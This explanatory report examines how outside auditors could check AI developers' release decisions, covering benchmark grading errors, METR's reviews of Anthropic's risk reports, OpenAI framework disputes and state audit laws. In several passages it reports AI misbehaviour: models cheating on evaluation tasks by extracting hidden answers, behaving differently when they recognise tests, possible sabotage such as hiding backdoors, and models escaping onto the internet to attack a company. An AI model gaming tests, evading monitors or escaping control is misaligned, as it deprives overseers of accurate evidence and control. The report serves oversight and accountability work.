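The auditor begins with the saved answers instead of rerunning the test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a second run might give 33 successes or 41 even if nobody made a mistake. The saved scores do add up to 36. The auditor then asks two specialists, who know neither the threshold nor the reported score, to mark all 200 answers.

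They find that the grading software was faulty on 12 tasks. For example, it rejected correct quantities expressed in unexpected units. It had scored all 12 answers as failures, but the specialists agree that eight were correct.

| Treatment of the 12 faulty tasks | Successes | Tasks | Rate | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | 36 | 200 | 18.0% | No |
| Drop the tasks | 36 | 188 | 19.1% | No |
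| Correct the scores | 44 | 200 | 22.0% | Yes |

The threshold is 40 successes out of 200, so counting four wrongly failed answers as successes would have been enough to change the decision. If the developer instead drops the faulty tasks, the model remains below 20% and the release stands.

Correcting the scores gives a better estimate here than dropping the 12 tasks, though dropping them may look more neutral. The model succeeded on eight of the 12 and only 36 of the other 188, so dropping them would remove the part of the test where it did best. Dropping a task would make more sense if the question were so badly written that specialists could not agree on an answer.

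But the auditor mainly needs to establish which rule the developer had stated. If its test plan required staff to correct faulty scores, the result should have been 22%, and the developer broke its own framework. If the plan required staff to drop faulty tasks, the release followed the stated rule, although the auditor could criticise that rule. If the plan did not cover faulty tasks, the stated criterion does not determine which figure to use, and the auditor should report both.

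The developer must therefore set the rule before it has the results. Otherwise it could find the faults, calculate the percentage with the faulty tasks dropped and with their scores corrected, choose the method that gives the lower figure, and then claim that it always uses that method.

The specialists also have to check the answers that passed, because an audit that looks only for wrongly failed answers can only raise the score. Suppose they find that five of the 36 successes were wrong because the software accepted incomplete answers. The corrected total falls from 44 to 39, or 19.5%, and the model is below the threshold again.

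Even perfect grading would leave some uncertainty, because the 200 tasks are a sample of the tasks the developer could have set. The 95% interval around 18% runs from about 13% to 24%, and a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score 18% or lower about 27% of the time. If the framework only requires a score below 20%, 18% is low enough. If it requires the developer to rule out a true rate of 20%, 18% is too high, and the model could succeed on at most 28 tasks (14%). The developer should also choose between these rules before the test.

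Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5.2. thezvi cites an estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, against a threshold of 2. He doesn't make clear who produced the estimate. The result was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repetitions of the calculation, so he argues that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. He is right, but this matters only if Anthropic's rule uses the top of the range rather than the best estimate.

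### Errors and scoring choices in real evaluations

Several recent corrections show that faults of this size occur. They concern capability measurements, not release decisions, and there is no evidence that any would have changed whether a developer released a model.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. The model reads a description of a fault in real software and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the set. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

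OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it audited (59.4%). For example, the tests for one problem required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct fixes failed. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be more flawed problems among the 362 it did not audit. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws on this scale could explain many of the remaining failures.

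OpenAI also found errors that inflated scores. Every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it supplied a detail missing from the description by recalling the software's release notes. An auditor who corrected only the wrongly failed answers would raise a score that was already partly inflated.

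OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249.

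Two careful reviews of the same tasks therefore differed by 49 tasks, or 6.7% of the benchmark. They differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while for 9.4% it was the fault the engineers chose most often. In the constructed audit, disagreement over only five of the eight corrected answers would have changed the decision. OpenAI says that its evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed results can misrepresent safety cases.

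A scoring choice can matter more than any error. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids, than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

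| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a result of 11.3 hours. This is a sensible way to measure what a model has shown it can do without cheating. But a model that cheated on a task might still have been able to solve it, so a developer that wants to be cautious about dangerous capabilities might prefer another rule.

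METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An auditor who only recomputed the published 11.3-hour figure would not have tested the main reason for the conclusion.

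Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found a mistake in its own calculation. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's estimated chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR meant to choose the values of *h* and β that best fitted the results, but its calculation also included a penalty that grew with β². This made the curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

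Other choices changed the results by more than this mistake did, although none of them was an error. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. (Developers might train a model on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not.) METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were better, because the curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. If a framework set its threshold at 10 hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed it with its actual results but not with the improved ones.

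### Proving which rule came first

A developer can write its rules for handling faulty tasks, cheating and uncertainty into a test plan. But if the only copy is on the developer's own computers, an auditor has to trust that nobody has edited the file or changed its date. Publishing the plan would solve this, but it might reveal dangerous test questions or let later models learn the answers.

A cryptographic commitment lets the developer commit publicly to the plan without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed using such commitments to hold automated decision-makers to their rules. The method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second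 file with the same fingerprint.

In the constructed audit, the developer would write down its rule before running the test, which is to correct the score if two specialists agree on the answer and otherwise drop the task. It would add a long random number to the file, calculate the file's fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint or send it to an independent timestamping service. After the release, it would give the auditor the same file. The auditor would recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the dated one. If they match, the developer had written this exact plan by that date.

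The random number keeps the plan secret in the meantime. Without it, a rival who guessed that the file contained either "drop faulty tasks" or "correct faulty scores" could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched.

A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain date, but the developer may have timestamped others too. It could commit to one plan that drops faulty tasks and another that corrects them, then show the auditor whichever suits the results. To prevent this, developers could list every commitment in a numbered public register and be required to show the auditor what each one says.

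The developer might also have run the test privately before it made the commitment. The auditor can look for this by checking the logs of computer use and the order of events. The developer should commit to the plan first, then to the checkpoint's fingerprint, then to the model's answers before anyone grades them. The scores and the decision memo come last. If staff find an unforeseen problem partway through, they can amend the plan, provided they record the reason and commit to the new version before working out how it affects the score.

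None of this proves that staff followed the plan, so the auditor still has to recompute the result. Kroll and colleagues also discussed zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a committed rule produces a certain result from committed data without revealing the rule or the data. These proofs suit calculations that software can do entirely. They would not help much with a test marked by specialists, because they cannot show that the specialists marked it properly.

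### Which methods transfer poorly

The statistical methods that work on grants are much weaker here because developers make few release decisions. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within only about ten weeks, but three decisions are far too few for a chance calculation like the one for the 40 grant applications. The thresholds may also change between releases, so the decisions may not follow the same rule. An auditor can analyse hundreds of answers from a single test to learn how the developer graded them, but this doesn't show how it decided to release the model.

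Invented cases could help a little. An auditor could give the people who approve releases fictional test results, such as those of a model that lacks two of the weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and ask whether CB-2 applies. Their answers would help show where they set the threshold. But they would know that no release depended on their answers, and they might be stricter with a fictional model than with one their company wants to sell.

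Many of these decisions also rest on judgement. OpenAI has to decide what counts as "many" hardened systems, and Anthropic what counts as "far from" replacing its researchers. An auditor cannot recompute such a judgement, but can check whether its factual premises match the test results, whether the developer treated similar models alike, and whether the developer's own experts disagreed. It would help if the experts wrote down before each test what result would change their minds, so that the auditor could compare this with what they did afterwards.

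GAO could compare DOGE's figures with a federal database that other agencies had filled in, but an AI developer usually writes or chooses the tests, runs them, and keeps the only complete records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent auditors verify developers' claims using non-public information, including governance records and staff interviews. Without such access, an auditor could do little more than check the arithmetic in figures the developer chose to provide.

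Unlike a loan file, a model may also change its behaviour when it is being examined. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often remarked that they might be in a test. Anthropic believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model did worse on a test because it recognised the test, the saved answers would understate its ability, and recomputing the score from them would repeat the error. The auditor would need evidence from outside the test, such as records of the model's ordinary work for the developer's own staff.

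## What have outside checks of AI developers' safety claims found so far?

No published outside check appears to have traced an AI developer's release decision through the developer's internal records. METR has come closest by reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. METR saw some confidential material and found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning, including a miscounted survey answer, but agreed with the main conclusions. Other checks have relied mostly on what developers publish.

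### METR's review of the sabotage report

The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of future models.

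METR started its review on 11 February, when Anthropic gave it the unredacted report. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and asked more than two dozen questions. It then judged the four general claims in Anthropic's argument.

| Anthropic's claim (shortened) | Does METR agree? | Significant problems in the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly | Yes |
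| Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Yes |
| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Yes | Yes |

METR accepted that the tests had found no dangerous goals, but this means little if the model could have hidden them. Many of the tests used scenarios that METR expected models to recognise as artificial. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, against five for Opus 4.5, though its set-up and checks differed between the two models.

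Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

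METR agreed overall that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about the model, but they cannot have been one of Anthropic's reasons for releasing it, because they came after the release.

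Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones in response. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. Without such a statement, nobody can test whether the model has them.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an audit of the evidence behind a threshold decision. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating its research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

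The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). Eleven employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It said that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

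In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. When METR later examined the survey more closely, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was therefore 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no clear answer. METR learned this only because it asked for details Anthropic had not published.

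The choice of whom to contact matters more than the missing answer. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested that the model was more capable, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Similarly, an auditor who rechecks only a model's failures can only raise its score. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

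The available answers were also too broad. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that they all thought it unlikely, even though 40% is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, a category that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. However, it told employees on the survey form that their answers would be one of the main inputs to the decision on that level, which fits its later statement that its conclusion rested primarily on the survey. This is good evidence that Anthropic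 applied its stated criterion, even though the criterion was weak.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's original report inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the original report.

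METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and restore the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the improvements. Leaving it out made the survey seem to rule out slightly more than it had. METR wrote one review of the original report and another that assumed these changes, and it recommends that people read the review of the original (METR, 2026). This is sensible because a review of only the corrected report would hide the error.

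### What METR did not see or control

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument but did not build an independent case about the risks of Opus 4.6. It mentions no minutes, approvals or release memo when describing the material Anthropic gave it. It therefore could not say who approved the model's release, when, or whether they had read the survey results.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either review, but it did not. The only change it obtained was to reword one minor objection in the sabotage review, because the original wording revealed confidential details about training. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. In future reviews, METR wants developers to be able to remove only sensitive information.

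METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI developers' internal use of AI. The participating companies had no approval rights over the resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

A review that covers only part of a report can also miss a serious problem. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated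 around 133 million exchanges.

An auditor could have looked for this gap by counting the exchanges on each platform, checking how many the filters had examined, and comparing the result with what Anthropic had said about the filters' coverage at the time. Such a gap would not show up in the filters' design.

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain (Anthropic, 2026). METR had relied partly on the absence of major incidents when it agreed with the lower estimate in March. The August estimate covers newer models, so it does not show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6, but it does show that evidence based on an absence of incidents can go out of date within months.

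Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, could have asked for an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when thezvi (2026) argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should.

### Did OpenAI leave out required safeguards?

OpenAI has faced a more direct accusation that it broke its own Preparedness Framework, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model rated "High" in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model to hit High for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more careful in the system card, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as High and activating the associated safeguards.

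According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for special protections against a model with High cyber capability deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before the release. It also alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, where it had said that High cyber capability was not always enough to require the extra safeguards.

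They disagree about what the stated criterion was, so a list of the safeguards in place would not resolve the disagreement. OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model that benefited from it. The company may have always read the rule this way, or it may have adopted this reading when the stricter one became inconvenient. Drafts of the framework and notes from discussions of earlier models could show which. S&P's analysts had likewise treated their change of formula as an interpretation of the criteria, so it did not go through the formal process for changing them.

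If the older records are ambiguous too, an auditor should report that the framework did not determine whether OpenAI needed the safeguards. That would be a weaker finding than a breach, but still a serious criticism of a safety rule.

A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High rather than Critical. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the model had exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's code, and that if the attack did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

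One such flaw does not meet the part of OpenAI's definition about "many" hardened systems, but the attack could meet the part about new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. An auditor would need to know how well defended the targets were, what instructions the model had, and how OpenAI's staff applied the definition after they learned of the attack.

### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies than METR's reviews, but in less depth. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

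Seven outside experts graded the companies, each covering the areas that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores or tell how much the experts disagreed.

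Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. On the institute's scale, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic received a C+ and the other two a C. OpenAI had earned a C+ in the previous edition and missed it this time by 0.02. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The scores are more informative than the letters because the institute rounds down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed.

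The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also finds it difficult to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure. A company that published an excellent framework and ignored it could outscore one that took more care but published little. Some indicators give companies credit for agreeing with a policy position, such as a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, or for cooperating with the institute by answering its survey.

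The index is more useful for showing where a developer's stated rule is too incomplete to audit. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the executives. It recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An auditor at OpenAI would need to see that group's advice as well as the final decision, just as the Australian auditors needed Sport Australia's list from before the minister's office changed it.

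### The claims in one system card

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 combines several kinds of evidence, and its summary includes support for the main conclusions.

| Conclusion | Main support | Outside testing cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have CB-2 (new weapons) capabilities | Anthropic's tests, and its judgement of which weaknesses are disqualifying | None |
| Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic's judgement | Results "consistent" with it |
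| No sustained doubling in the pace of development | Anthropic's internal measures | Results "consistent" with it |
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Assessment in the August risk report | None |
| No indication of new offensive cyber abilities | Anthropic's tests | None |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design among those who tested the model before its release. This is an improvement on Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed only after release. But a test result can be consistent with a conclusion without supporting it, because the test may have been too easy or too short to contradict it. An auditor would want the testers' own reports and a record of what the testers requested but didn't receive.

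The conclusion about misalignment depends heavily on older work. Anthropic says its assessment "remains" what it was in August, a month before it released Opus 5.5. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR had objected to a similar argument, that the new model resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough to share its good behaviour. METR thought the models differed too much in scale and training for Opus 4.5's record to offer much reassurance. An auditor should ask what Anthropic did to check that its August reasoning still applied to Opus 5.5.

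More recently, Opus 5.5 achieved the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. METR's concern about models recognising artificial scenarios also applies to this measurement.

Anthropic also uses its own models to check its models. It relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade the answers in some tests of Opus 4.6, and its August risk report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may share the blind spots of the one it is checking. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their verdicts.

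The card includes some unflattering measurements. In agent tests without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results, but its summary does not give a refusal rate that would have stopped the release. An auditor could therefore confirm the figures without learning whether they affected the decision to release the model.

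Decisions not to release a model could help auditors identify the criteria a developer actually applies. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Comparing Model 2's results with those of released models, as a bank examiner compares refused and approved loans, might show what results Anthropic requires for release. But Anthropic may have held the model back because of cost, or may never have meant to sell it.

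### Rewriting the rule

A developer can remove a mismatch between its rule and its conduct by changing the rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now decide whether to pause based partly on its position relative to competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the system of voluntary pledges was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

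The argument for Anthropic's change is that a developer that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. That might be correct, and a pledge that nobody expects a company to keep is of little use. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including risks that would exist anyway because of other developers, and said it would work towards having outsiders review the reports. The reports give auditors more evidence, but the new rule makes it harder to show that Anthropic should have stopped, because auditors would have to assess its competitors' progress and safeguards as well as Anthropic's own.

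In such cases, an auditor needs to know which version of the policy applied at the time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three weeks before the new policy took effect, so an auditor should judge that release by the old version, including the pledge. The survey of 16 employees also predates the change, although Anthropic used it again in a risk report under the new policy. By August, Anthropic had changed the policy again, revising two capability thresholds and the rules on what it may redact from risk reports and how it has them reviewed.

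The auditor also has to find out what the developer knew when it changed the rule. Suppose the developer in the constructed audit learns that its model's true score is 22%, raises the threshold from 20% to 25%, and releases the model a week later. To be accurate, the auditor would have to report both that the decision matched the published rule in force at release and that the developer changed the rule after learning that the model failed the old one.

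## Who could carry out such audits of AI developers, and with what powers?

An auditor who wants to compare a release decision with its stated criteria needs the internal records of that decision, which a developer may provide voluntarily or because a law requires it. METR could ask Anthropic for documents but had no right to receive them, and Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its reviews. As of December 2026, most US state laws on the subject deal with what developers publish, and the first mandatory audits are more than a year away.

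### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with four levels of assurance, meaning how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusions.

| Assurance | Duration | Main access | Possible conclusion about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests found no sign of a dangerous capability |
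| Moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, full safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | The developer's results are reproducible, and staff followed the release rule |
| High | Several years | All models, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Staff followed the rule, and the developer is unlikely to have hidden a significant departure |
| Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Staff followed the rule, even allowing for a determined effort to deceive auditors |

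An auditor needs at least moderate assurance to say whether a developer applied its stated criteria. One of the paper's sample conclusions at this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The auditor would read release checklists and decision records, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks could reveal that the developer had reported only its favourable test results.

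But an auditor at this level examines only a sample and assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Moderate assurance can reveal a mismatch, but a company that gave a pretext might also withhold the records that would expose it. High assurance is better for finding a pretext because the auditor can examine any decision and read internal messages. The Australian auditors had such powers when they obtained the emails of the minister's advisers.

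In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described limited assurance as the highest level reached in current practice. They thought moderate assurance would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that high assurance might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic went somewhat beyond limited assurance, since METR read an unredacted risk report. But METR at first took Anthropic's account of the employee survey at face value, as auditors providing limited assurance generally do with a company's statements.

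An audit can also be right about the system it examined but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may check a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. For example, Anthropic had biological-weapons filters, but they did not run on the platforms its contractors used. A developer can also change a model's filters or tools after an audit, so the paper recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change.

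The paper's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance, $1 million or more for moderate assurance, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels. Several state laws apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, though developers have an equally obvious interest in resisting audits.

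### The developers' own version

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives outsiders a narrower role. The report describes what the forum's members do or have considered doing. Outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test the model by their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report explicitly excludes broader auditing and checks on compliance with regulations.

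Confirmation is the closest of these to an audit of stated reasons. Assessors may repeat a test, especially if the result was close to a threshold. They may check whether a test measures what it should, for example whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. They may also review the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, much as METR did for Opus 4.6.

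All of this can show that a developer had good reasons to release a model, but not that the people who approved the release relied on those reasons. The finding that Huntsville was a reasonable choice for Space Command has the same limit.

The forum says that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, when the developer can still improve the tests. This is good advice for improving tests, but a reviewer who helped design a test should not later audit how the developer used it.

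### State laws that rely on published documents

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps they took to fulfil the framework. They can do this in a system card, which outsiders can then compare with the framework, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

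SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer complied with its framework. A developer that claims to have followed its release rule when it did not could break the law. But statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith are exempt, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so an honest slip in a calculation would probably be exempt. The ban therefore applies mainly to carelessness and pretext, and pretext is very hard to prove from published documents. The state's attorney general could seek internal records in an investigation, but the law gives outside auditors no such right. Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

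New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will monitor developers. The department can also write rules to implement the Act, and it might use them to require better records of release decisions. The agency overseeing California's law has no broad rulemaking power. Under the New York Act, developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

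A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives auditors a dated explanation for each such change. But the wording appears to let a developer raise a threshold, release a model under it the next day, and publish the change four weeks later. An auditor would need the internal versions to know which rule applied when the model was released.

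A bill in the New York State Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the developer had complied with its framework and whether its redactions were lawful. It would also identify where the framework should be clearer so that compliance is easier to assess, which would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

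### Laws about auditors

California passed two more laws in September 2026, but neither requires developers to submit to an audit. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out, by January 2028, how it will recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. Developers might still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit done to the recognised standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

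AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how the legislature weakened the rules on independence as the bill advanced. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. That would leave an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later with a reason to be lenient.

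Illinois is the first US state to require the audits themselves. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, explains that the developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

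The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. An auditor probably couldn't check that this review had happened without seeing who approved the release and what they had read. Release records should therefore count as reasonably necessary, although a developer could dispute this. The bill also requires the auditor to explain each material deviation and its rationale, which could help readers tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

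The Illinois text requires developers to keep the audit report and any redacted information, but it does not expressly require them to record why they approved a release. If an auditor finds no such record, the right to see everything will not help. US rating agencies, by contrast, must document the controls that keep them to their published methods.

Federal agencies could also challenge these laws, since the Trump administration has told them to contest state AI rules it considers too burdensome. Wilson Sonsini wrote in July that the California and New York laws had faced no federal challenge, but that the audit requirement might make Illinois's law a more likely target.

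### The European Commission's powers

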